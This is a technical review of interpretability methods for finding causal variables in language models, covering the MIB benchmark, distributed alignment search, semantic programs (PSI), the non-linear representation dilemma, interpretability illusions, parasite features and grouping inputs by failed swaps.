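Researchers had mostly evaluated these methods on tasks of their own choosing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks covers finding circuits. The other covers causal variables and supplies the language models, the prompts, the high-level models and the pairs to swap. Entrants provide a way of re-expressing an activation and choose which of the resulting coordinates represent each variable.

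In the multiple-choice tasks, for example, the high-level model finds the position of the correct option and then gives the label at that position. In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the source's carry of 0 into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with plain neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. For every method except DAS, they trained a mask to select the neurons, components or features that best matched the variable. The table gives the IIA on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

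| Method | Position of correct option, simple questions | Position of correct option, science questions | Carry | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
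| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS usually performed best, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions to fit the variable. SAE features were generally no better than plain neurons when using the same information from the high-level model. This counts against using SAEs to locate a variable somebody has already named, but it doesn't show whether they can suggest variables nobody has named.

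No method convincingly located the carry, and results on Gemma-2 2B, a smaller Google model, were at chance. These models may not use a carry, or they may encode it in a way that no set of linear directions can capture. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is correct.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) used an unsupervised method that divides activations according to their local geometry. The method beat earlier unsupervised methods on the multiple-choice and city tasks and was often competitive with supervised ones, but like those earlier methods, it needed a mask trained for each named variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that both entries for causal variables in a competition based on the benchmark extended DAS with non-linear maps. These entries' scores call for caution, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that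 such a map can reach over 80% IIA even on an untrained network.

### Declaring answers instead of an algorithm

All these variants of DAS need a high-level model that can be run to produce the predicted answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, pointed out that the test does not require one. IIA compares the network's output with the high-level model's output under an intervention, regardless of how the high-level model computed it. So an investigator could state what the output should be without writing an algorithm to produce it.

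Muratore and Mathis's method, PSI, requires a list of the answers that the variable can produce for a given prompt, and a transfer rule that specifies how the network's preference among those answers should change after a swap. They call the list and the rule together a semantic program.

Muratore and Mathis give the example of a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The correct option, brown, is second. If the variable is the position of the correct option, the list is the labels in prompt order, (X, C, P, A). Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. These probabilities sum to 0.85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the network's reading of the variable.

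A source question might have the labels K, B, Q and D, with the fourth option correct. The transfer rule replaces the base's reading with the source's. If the network is as confident about the source as it is about the base, the target is (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82), and after the swap the network should answer A, the fourth label in the coconut question. PSI doesn't require the correct answer to either question, because it takes both readings from the frozen network.

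Training then proceeds much as in DAS. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of answer *i* after the swap, *Z* for the sum of these probabilities, *q* for the reading they give, and τ for the target. The loss for one pair is

$$-\sum_i \tau_i\log p_i = H(\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,q)-\log Z$$

*H*(τ), the entropy of the target, doesn't depend on the subspace. The KL term measures how far the new reading is from the target. The last term favors keeping the network's probability on the listed answers. Muratore and Mathis dropped it for most tasks but kept it for addition, where an answer spans several tokens.

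For the facts about cities, if the prompt asks about the attribute being changed, the target is that attribute's value in the source. Otherwise, the target is the base's value for the attribute the prompt asks about. This rule serves the same purpose as the Iso terms in multi-task DAS.

### How well PSI works

On the multiple-choice, science and addition tasks, PSI's best layer matched or beat the published DAS score in all but two cases, where it was about a point lower. But the published DAS runs had less data and less training. When Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS with the same budget at one site in Gemma-2 2B, it scored 91.7%, while versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. So PSI is about as accurate as DAS and needs less from the investigator.

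PSI did worse than DAS on every city attribute. For continents on Llama-3.1, it averaged 64%, compared with 75% for DAS and 62% for a random subspace of the same size. Muratore and Mathis attribute PSI's lower scores to the network's readings, which were often spread over many of the listed answers. When the readings are spread out, a target taken from them can't clearly favor one answer.

Taking targets from the network helps when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on science questions that Gemma answered correctly about 80% of the time. In swaps where Gemma had got the source question wrong, the base took on the source's wrong answer 85.9% of the time with PSI and 72.1% of the time with a subspace trained on the correct answers. The higher rate is better if the goal is to learn what the network is doing, because the wrong answer is the one the network gave.

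PSI can also set a variable without a source prompt. The investigator requests a reading, and a learned matrix *G* turns the difference between the requested and current readings into a change to the activation, inside the same subspace. (The method measures this difference in log-odds.) Training the subspace and *G* together adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{request}}$$

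With PSI, the network gave the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases at the multiple-choice site in Gemma, compared with 81.7% when the same kind of controller was added to a subspace from DAS. For the carry in addition, which has only two possible answers, PSI's rate was 63.7%. The 94.8% measures control over the answer, not how well the method locates a variable. Training for control lowered the accuracy of ordinary swaps by 1.9 points.

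How much work PSI saves depends on the variable. Listing the labels of four options takes no knowledge of the answer, but listing the possible answers for the carry in 47 + 28, which are 75 and 65, means working out the sum with and without the carry. Even on multiple choice, PSI saves less work than the phrase "no algorithm" suggests, because the benchmark's own high-level model looks up the correct option's position in a table without explaining how to find it. PSI replaces that table with the network's own answers.

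### A location and an encoding for a variable somebody named

Changing the list in a semantic program changes the variable. If the list for the coconut question is all 26 letters of the alphabet, the same transfer rule tests for the answer's letter instead of its position. Copying from the source question should then produce D, the source's letter, whereas the position model predicts A. The investigator can use PSI to look for either variable but has to decide which.

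These methods do discover where a network holds a variable and in what form, which nobody has to specify in advance. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with capital letters as labels, then tested them on questions with other labels. With lowercase letters, the swaps worked every time. When the source had digits and the base had capitals, they still worked on more than 92% of pairs, so the subspace holds the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels. When the source had capitals and the base had digits, they worked on fewer than half, which suggests that Gemma also uses something else when it has to answer with a digit.

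A learned location can still mislead researchers about what the variable is. The original DAS experiments included a BERT model that judged whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, as when "taxi" in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" is replaced by "car". The proposed causal model had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entailed its counterpart in the second. DAS found subspaces for both variables with 100% IIA.

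The researchers then learned a second set of axes inside the entailment subspace, this time looking for the identity of one of the words, and found it with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace that had seemed to represent "taxi entails car" instead stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same check on the equality network found nothing above chance, so that network does seem to represent equality itself. DAS could distinguish between these explanations in both cases, but only after somebody had thought of word or object identity as the alternative.

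## When a flexible alignment creates the match it reports

The rotation that DAS learns is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that the proposed variable has its own coordinates. The map must be invertible so that the swapped coordinates can be converted back into neuron values, but it doesn't have to be a rotation. Some networks seem to store information along circles and other curves, which is a good reason to try a more flexible map when looking for such a variable. But a flexible enough map can carry out the proposed computation by itself, so a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may reflect what the map can do and provide hardly any evidence about the network.

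### Any algorithm, any network that solves the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a theorem about what happens without any limit on the map. Take any network that solves a task, and any high-level model that also solves it. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two match perfectly, for every swap of values that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
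2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the model computes them, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
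5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Text and digital images satisfy the first. The paper proves the second for transformers (the design behind most language models) with random weights, ignoring rounding. In a check of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, no two produced the same activations. The third can fail in principle for language models with very large vocabularies, though in practice they seem able to produce every token.

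The three digits illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a network adds *x*, *y* and *z*, and one of its hidden layers keeps enough information to identify the whole input. One proposed model adds *x* and *y* first, and a rival adds *y* and *z* first. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives 12 in the first model and 15 in the rival.

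1. Give every input a code, such as its digits run together, and choose a map that writes the code into two coordinates. One coordinate is for the proposed variable and the other is spare. The base becomes (123, 123) and the source becomes (459, 459).
2. Copy the variable's coordinate from the source. The base is now (459, 123).
3. No input produces this mixture by itself, so nothing yet determines which activation the map should turn it back into.
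4. To match the first model, pick an activation that makes the rest of the network output 12. To match the rival, pick one that makes it output 15.

Doing this for every pair of inputs gives either model an IIA of 100% on the same network. The map never has to use an activation twice, because infinitely many activations close to one that clearly produces a 12 also produce a 12. With more variables, the proof builds the map layer by layer in the same way.

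The map in this proof is a lookup table of the proposed model's answers, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some activation. A rotation has much less freedom, because once training has set its axes, those axes also determine which activation every mixture of base and source maps back to.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not be able to find it. To test how close training comes to such a map in practice, the same researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network.

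The first experiment used the equality puzzle from the original DAS experiments. With rotations, the score for the model that computes two equalities fell substantially in the network's third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network holds those equalities. With the flexible map, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they were held. The flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

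Another experiment is more telling because the researchers knew in advance which algorithm each network should contain. The input was six objects in three pairs, and the correct output was "true" if the first and second pairs both matched or the second and third pairs both matched. One algorithm evaluates those two conditions separately. A second algorithm checks the second pair once, then checks whether either of the other pairs matches. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm, then looked for both algorithms in the layer they had trained in each network.

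| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for the right algorithm | IIA for the wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate conditions | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Two separate conditions | Flexible | about 100% | almost as high |
| Second pair checked once | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Second pair checked once | Flexible | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear maps, the kind DAS uses, identified the right algorithm both times, but the flexible map couldn't distinguish between the algorithms.

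Even so, a trained map is less flexible than the lookup table in the proof. In the equality puzzle, a model whose only variable was the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every map. The flexible map scored over 99% on its training data when it had 1,000 examples, but no higher than 55% when it had 1.28 million. It was probably too small to represent such a complicated function. So a flexible map can't fit every model in practice, but a researcher who gets a high score can't easily tell whether the proposed model was just easy to fit.

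The larger experiments used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed causal model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four language models tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet the flexible map perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with the causal model. It also aligned the trained versions of the two smaller models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, although less accurately than their untrained versions.

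These cases fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because a swap rewrites part of the activation before the computation continues. If the map has learned which answer the proposed model gives, it can insert an activation that produces that answer, whether or not the network could have computed it on its own.

An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the same search does just as well on random weights, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm. By this standard, the flexible map's perfect score on the 410-million-parameter model provides no such evidence.

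Linear maps did better by the same standard. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right at around step 3,000 of training. A flexible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The researchers tended to see this as evidence that the model encodes the variable linearly, but said they couldn't formally justify the inference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have been learning part of the task too.

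Researchers had much the same dispute earlier over probes. A complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. They proposed controls for memorisation and penalties for complexity, but did not agree on how complex a probe should be.

### Testing the map on new names

In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sets used the same names but had no sentences in common. The researchers repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with different names for training and testing. Even the flexible map then produced no alignment on the untrained network. On the trained network, the flexible map still scored perfectly, and a linear map scored reasonably well.

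This is a good reply to the theorem. A lookup table doesn't work for names that aren't in it, but if the trained network does keep track of the order of the names, a map that finds this information should work for any names. Testing on new names restored the difference between a network that can do the task and one that can't, without any limit on the shape of the map.

The reply is based on only one task and one model size. Its experiment distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but interchange interventions are usually meant to distinguish between two algorithms that both solve the task, and the experiment didn't include a second algorithm. It also depended on someone noticing that new sentences were too easy a test and that new names might be harder.

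### Reaching the output through an unused neuron

The problem remains even when the map is restricted to rotations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap along a single direction produces the predicted effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

A network with three neurons can show how this works. Suppose that on an input *x* their activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and that the network's output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero on every input. The output is therefore *x*, and it comes entirely from the third neuron.

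With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the third neuron unchanged.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it should if this direction carried *x*. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and passes it to the output through the second, a route that carries no information without an intervention.

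Makelov and colleagues considered such a subspace a false explanation because it depends on a part of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger (a coauthor of both papers) and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They pointed out that a network's genuine representation of a variable may not be perpendicular to the part that later layers ignore, so some overlap is normal. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation and evaluates the intervention.

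The point about overlap is sound. Suppose a network has two neurons that both hold *x*, and later layers read only the second. The activations then lie along (1, 1), and swapping in the value along that direction from an input where *x* is 5 turns (1, 1) into (5, 5). Half of this direction is a neuron that later layers ignore, but the result is the state that the network reaches when *x* is 5. In the three-neuron network, the swap gives the second neuron a value of 2, which no input produces. So one might hope to catch illusions by checking whether a swap leaves the network in a state that it could have reached on some input without the swap.

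### Gender that appears to control number

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check isn't enough. It describes false matches that link two directions the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and the other changes the output. The paper calls this combination a parasite feature.

Their main example comes from English grammar. The verb in "the man is" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on its gender. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for gender (negative for masculine, positive for feminine) and one for number (negative for singular, positive for plural), and later layers use only the number coordinate to choose the verb. "The man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1).

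We can now propose a false model in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". To test it, we use "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swap along the direction (1, 1).

1. The source minus the base is (6, 0). They differ only in gender.
2. The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1) is (3, 3).
3. Adding it to the base gives (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

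The number coordinate has changed from −1 to 2, so the network now scores "are" above "is". Changing a man to a woman seems to have made the verb plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −4), and the network scores "is" above "are", as the false model also predicts.

A rotation can only do this if the gap between the genders is wide enough. The swap takes the difference between source and base along one direction and adds it to the base along that same direction, so at most half of the gender gap reaches the number coordinate. If the two subjects were at (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1), the swap could raise the number coordinate to at most −0.5, and the verb would stay singular.

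A general linear map doesn't have this limit because it can read along one direction, *r*, and write along another, *w*:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w,\qquad r\cdot w=1$$

In the original example, let *r* be (1, 0) and *w* be (1, ⅓). The swap reads a difference of 6 in gender and adds (6, 2) to the base, which gives (3, 1), the state expected for "the women". Neither input was plural, but this is an ordinary state for the network, so a check for unusual states would find nothing wrong.

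Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever some direction separates the inputs into the two groups, some other direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart compared with the scatter inside each group. The gap has to be large enough because a map that amplifies it also amplifies the scatter, and too much scatter would change the output even when base and source belong to the same group. These conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, including a wider gap.

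### Agreement and addition in real language models

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. It rotates the activation, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and copies one of them from the source.

They trained this map on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, then tested it on 50 other pairs. Its effect was strong in many layers, and stronger than that of a rotation alone. The experiment also worked in Qwen2-1.5B, where the extended map's best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form, relative to the original one, by about 17 on average, compared with 8 for a rotation. It worked in GPT-2 Medium too, but there an ordinary rotation, as in standard DAS, was just as good at making gender appear to control number (about 13, compared with 12 for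 the extended map). For comparison, swapping the subject's real number in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

This example is too easy in one respect, because nobody would propose the false model and it fails a much simpler test. After "the woman", a competent model predicts "is" and the false model predicts "are", so their outputs differ even without an intervention. The researchers therefore had to measure how far each swap shifted the odds instead of how often the outputs matched.

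Two-digit addition is a more serious case because the proposed variable, the carry, is plausible and Llama-3.1 8B gets 99% of the sums right. DAS had failed to locate the carry convincingly in the MIB benchmark. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, copying the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The extended map could produce such changes reliably, which a rotation could not, and it worked best in layer 20. This result alone would suggest that the extended map had found a carry that DAS had missed.

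Sutter and colleagues then retrained the map on the same inputs, but now the swap had to raise or lower the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With 7, the answer in the example should change from 91 to 84. No method of addition has a carry worth 7, yet the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number they tried.

### Ways to catch a false match

Asking for an impossible result, like a carry worth 7, is an easy and effective control. It shows that a high score at this location, with this map, is not evidence for a carry. Llama may still have a carry, and Sutter and colleagues say that the real variable might exist in some other form.

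They also removed the two coordinates that the map had found. If Llama needed them for addition, its accuracy should have dropped. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than expected by chance, but far too small for something as important as the carry. However, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small drop doesn't prove that the component was unused.

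For their third check, they moved prompts to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and mapped how the output changed at each one. For genuine subject-verb number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects already lay in the region where the model prefers singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region where it prefers plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, and all the original prompts lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The gender example has the same layout, with "the man" and "the woman" far apart but both on the singular side.

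Testing on new words exposed the lookup tables, but it is less help here. In a further experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." The extended map learned to make the topic control the verdict, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on nouns and adjectives it had not seen in training, a swap between topics still made the intended verdict about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The map could generalise because Llama does have directions that distinguish food from entertainment and change the verdict, even though the link the map makes between them is false.

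An untrained network would probably be a weak control for the same reason, since training produces many of the directions that a parasite feature relies on.

All of these checks depend on a judgement that the two directions are unrelated, a notion Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English grammar. The carry is less clear, because whether the units add up to 10 or more is relevant to the tens digit, so the study needed the extra experiments.

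### Can theory say which maps to allow?

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before researchers trained alignment maps by gradient descent. Under an early account, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. Critics objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would count as a computer.

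Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as the stricter requirement, under which the mapping has to get the effects of interventions right as well as the ordinary sequence of states. They recognise that this leaves open which mappings to allow, and that a looser rule lets in too many claims about what a system represents. In the tradition they draw on, what a state represents depends on its role in the system, including its causes and effects. They argue that these questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction.

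This gives a good reason to reject the lookup table, which can't predict anything about a name it hasn't seen. The idea of a causal role also explains what is wrong with a parasite feature. In the gender example, when the network runs normally, the subject's gender affects only one half of the combined direction and only the other half affects the verb, so neither half carries the effect of gender to the verb. But to apply this criterion, a researcher must already know what each half does, which is the kind of fact the alignment was supposed to uncover.

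One of their examples shows how hard it is to go further. A circuit takes four bits. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, *B*₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. A second device computes the same output differently. One part, *D*₁, also records whether the first two bits are equal, but the rest of the device doesn't use it. Another part, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies *D*₂.

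Geiger and colleagues show that an invertible map turns the second device into the first. The map renames *D*₁ as *B*₁ and defines *B*₂ as 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree and 0 otherwise. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and the output is 0. If *B*₁ is then set to 0 while *B*₂ is held at 0, *D*₂ has to change to 1 to keep disagreeing with *D*₁, and the output becomes 1, as the circuit predicts. *D*₁ has no connection to the output in the original device, but in the new coordinates it becomes one of the output's causes.

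Testing generalisation can't rule this map out, because the map works on all 16 inputs and for every intervention that can be translated. The two descriptions differ only in what counts as changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Allowing only linear maps would exclude this one, since no linear map can compute whether two bits agree. But that restriction would need its own justification, and it would still allow parasite features.

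The argument from generalisation and prediction therefore lets researchers reject particular alignments, but it doesn't provide a general rule for which maps are acceptable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* takes a similar position in its practical advice, recommending linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise a case-by-case trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

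## Revising a proposed model from the inputs on which it fails

A proposed model that passes 78% of its swaps may be slightly wrong about every input, or right about some inputs and wrong about the rest. In the second case, whatever distinguishes the two groups of inputs may be a variable that the model lacks. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for revising the model.

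Researchers had grouped inputs in a similar way before, but only to measure a proposed model's partial success, not to change the model. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, and Geiger and colleagues, in the 2021 BERT study, looked for the largest set of inputs on which a proposed model held perfectly.

### Linking inputs whose swaps work in both directions

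The procedure has four steps.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap points to a fault in the explanation and not to an ordinary mistake by the network.
2. Find a location for the proposed variable, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Take every pair of inputs and swap in both directions. Link the two inputs if both outputs match the proposed model's predictions, then look for large groups in which nearly every pair has a link.
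4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

Finding the largest fully linked group would take too long, so Li and colleagues approximate it. Their search starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most links. At each step it adds the input that leaves the group most densely linked, as long as at least 98% of the group's pairs have links. It then sets aside the largest of the ten groups and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. The inputs left over at the end form one final group.

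If the classifier does well on new inputs, the groups are unlikely to be an accident of the sample. The features the classifier relies on may also help a person describe what the inputs in a group have in common.

### Recovering a formula from its output

Li and colleagues tried the procedure on a task with a known formula. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens, *t*₀ to *t*₅, and answer true or false according to

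$$y=(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". *o*₁ is true if *t*₂ and *t*₄ differ, *o*₂ is true if *t*₀ and *t*₅ differ, and *o*₃ is true if *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the same. Training used only inputs and answers, and the network got 99.7% of test cases right.

The starting model had a single variable, the answer. Using DAS, Li and colleagues found an almost perfect match for it at the final position, as expected in any network that gets the task right. They also found a partial match at an earlier position in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78, and chose to study this one. The inputs there fell into a main group, in which *o*₁ ∧ *o*₂ (which they call *o*₄) was false, and a second group, in which it was true.

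If the location holds only *o*₃, a swap makes the network combine the base's *o*₄ with the source's *o*₃, whereas the starting model predicts the source's complete answer.

| *o*₄ in the base | *o*₄ in the source | Network's output | Prediction | When they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's *o*₃ | Source's *o*₃ | Always |
| True | True | True | True | Always |
| True | False | True | Source's *o*₃ | If the source's *o*₃ is true |
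| False | True | Source's *o*₃ | True | If the source's *o*₃ is true |

If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, the IIA is 81%, close to the measured figure. The largest fully linked group consists of the inputs with *o*₄ false, which are three quarters of the total. A separate search found *o*₃ at this location, which supports this explanation.

The result depends on the mix of inputs, though. Inputs with *o*₃ true are also linked to each other, whatever the value of *o*₄. They make up only half of the inputs here, but if *o*₃ were true 90% of the time, they would form the largest group, and the same search could point to *o*₃ instead of *o*₄.

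For the second pass, Li and colleagues made *o*₄ a separate variable and used DAS to look for it in the network. They found it almost perfectly at one location and partially at an earlier one. When they grouped the inputs by swaps at the earlier location, *o*₁ was always false in the main group.

The failed swaps explain this. When only *o*₂ is true in the base and only *o*₁ is true in the source, *o*₄ is false in both, so copying it should leave the answer false. But if the location holds *o*₁ alone, the network combines the source's true *o*₁ with the base's true *o*₂, and the answer becomes true. Li and colleagues concluded that *o*₄ has two parts, *o*₁ and *o*₂, which completes the formula.

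This pass is less convincing than the first. When *o*₁ is false, *o*₄ is false too, so no swap inside the main group should change anything, and even a location with no influence would pass them all. Also, if the location holds exactly *o*₁, the inputs with *o*₂ false form an equally large group in which every pair is linked. The groups therefore narrow down the possible variables but don't identify which one is correct.

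### Two formulas with the same answers

The network could have learned a different formula that always gives the same answer:

$$y=(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$$

The groups can distinguish the two, although no test of ordinary accuracy can. If all three conditions are false in the base and only *o*₃ is true in the source, the starting model predicts that copying the answer from the source will make the output true.

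If the network uses the intended formula and the location holds *o*₃, the swap makes the output true. The reverse swap also works, so the two inputs are linked. If the network instead uses the alternative and the location holds *o*₁ ∨ *o*₃, the swap makes that part true, but the base's *o*₂ ∨ *o*₃ is still false, so the output stays false and the inputs are not linked. The alternative would divide the inputs by *o*₂ ∨ *o*₃, but Li and colleagues found that *o*₄ divided them. They also found a location for *o*₄, which the alternative never computes.

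This is good evidence against the alternative in this network, though not against every other procedure.

### Groups that do not reveal a missing variable

Li and colleagues also applied the method to *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of facts. They used multi-task DAS to look for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that encodes a city's language and can be changed without affecting the city's country, continent or other attributes. The result was poor, with an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data and links between only about 10% of pairs.

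One group consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

Even this conclusion is doubtful. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect would pass the test on such pairs. That subspace would produce one group for each language, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. The definition Li and colleagues use lacks the 2021 study's safeguard against such groups.

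Inputs can also fall into clear groups when the proposed model is correct but the location is badly chosen. In the earlier network with two copies of *x* + *y*, overwriting only one copy works in both directions only when the two inputs have the same sum. The inputs therefore form one group for each sum, even though the two-step model is complete.

### How people diagnosed a similar failure

The third experiment repeats a diagnosis that people had already made. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about lists, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier papers had suggested, mostly from evidence on short lists, that a model finds the position of the right clause, here the fourth, and retrieves the item from it.

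Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model carries forward the name in the question and looks for the clause that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries forward a pointer to the answer itself. They reasoned that a model that reads left to right needs such a pointer for questions like "Who loves tea?", because the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" and so cannot hold information about it.

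They then designed pairs of inputs for which the mechanisms would produce different answers. If the base is the question about Tim, the source could be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

| What the swap copies | Value in the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | Second | Jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |
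| Nothing relevant | None | Tea |

When Gemma-2 2B was given lists of 20 clauses, position almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms had more influence there, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the predicted one.

The swap might have copied a pointer to "pie" or just the word. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", which did not appear in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. This suggests that the earlier layer holds a pointer, which fails when the word it points to is not in the base.

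Li and colleagues tested the positional account on lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer". Only 24% of pairs had links. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the other group of questions about the six clauses between them. A rule based on these positions gave a group with an IIA of 90% and links between 81% of pairs. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave a group with an IIA of 98% and links between 97% of pairs, so position alone does not quite describe the boundary between the two groups.

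The search found where the positional account fails without anyone inspecting the clauses one by one. To learn what the model does in the middle of the list, people still had to think of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms and build inputs that distinguish them. The groups were also unusually easy to describe, because the clause's position was already the variable in the proposed model.

### Combining several partial models

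If different causal models work for different inputs, researchers can keep them all and specify when each applies. Pîslar and colleagues call the result a combined causal model. For example, a combined model for adding three numbers might add *x* and *y* first when *x* is at most 3, *y* and *z* first when *x* is between 4 and 6, and all three at once otherwise. Each input activates the variables of only one of these simpler models.

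Inputs that no informative model explains go to the trivial model. This explains nothing if every input goes there, but using one informative model for all inputs is a strong claim that may often be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and the share of inputs that an informative model covers. The researcher sets a minimum IIA, and a greedy search covers as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA at or above that minimum.

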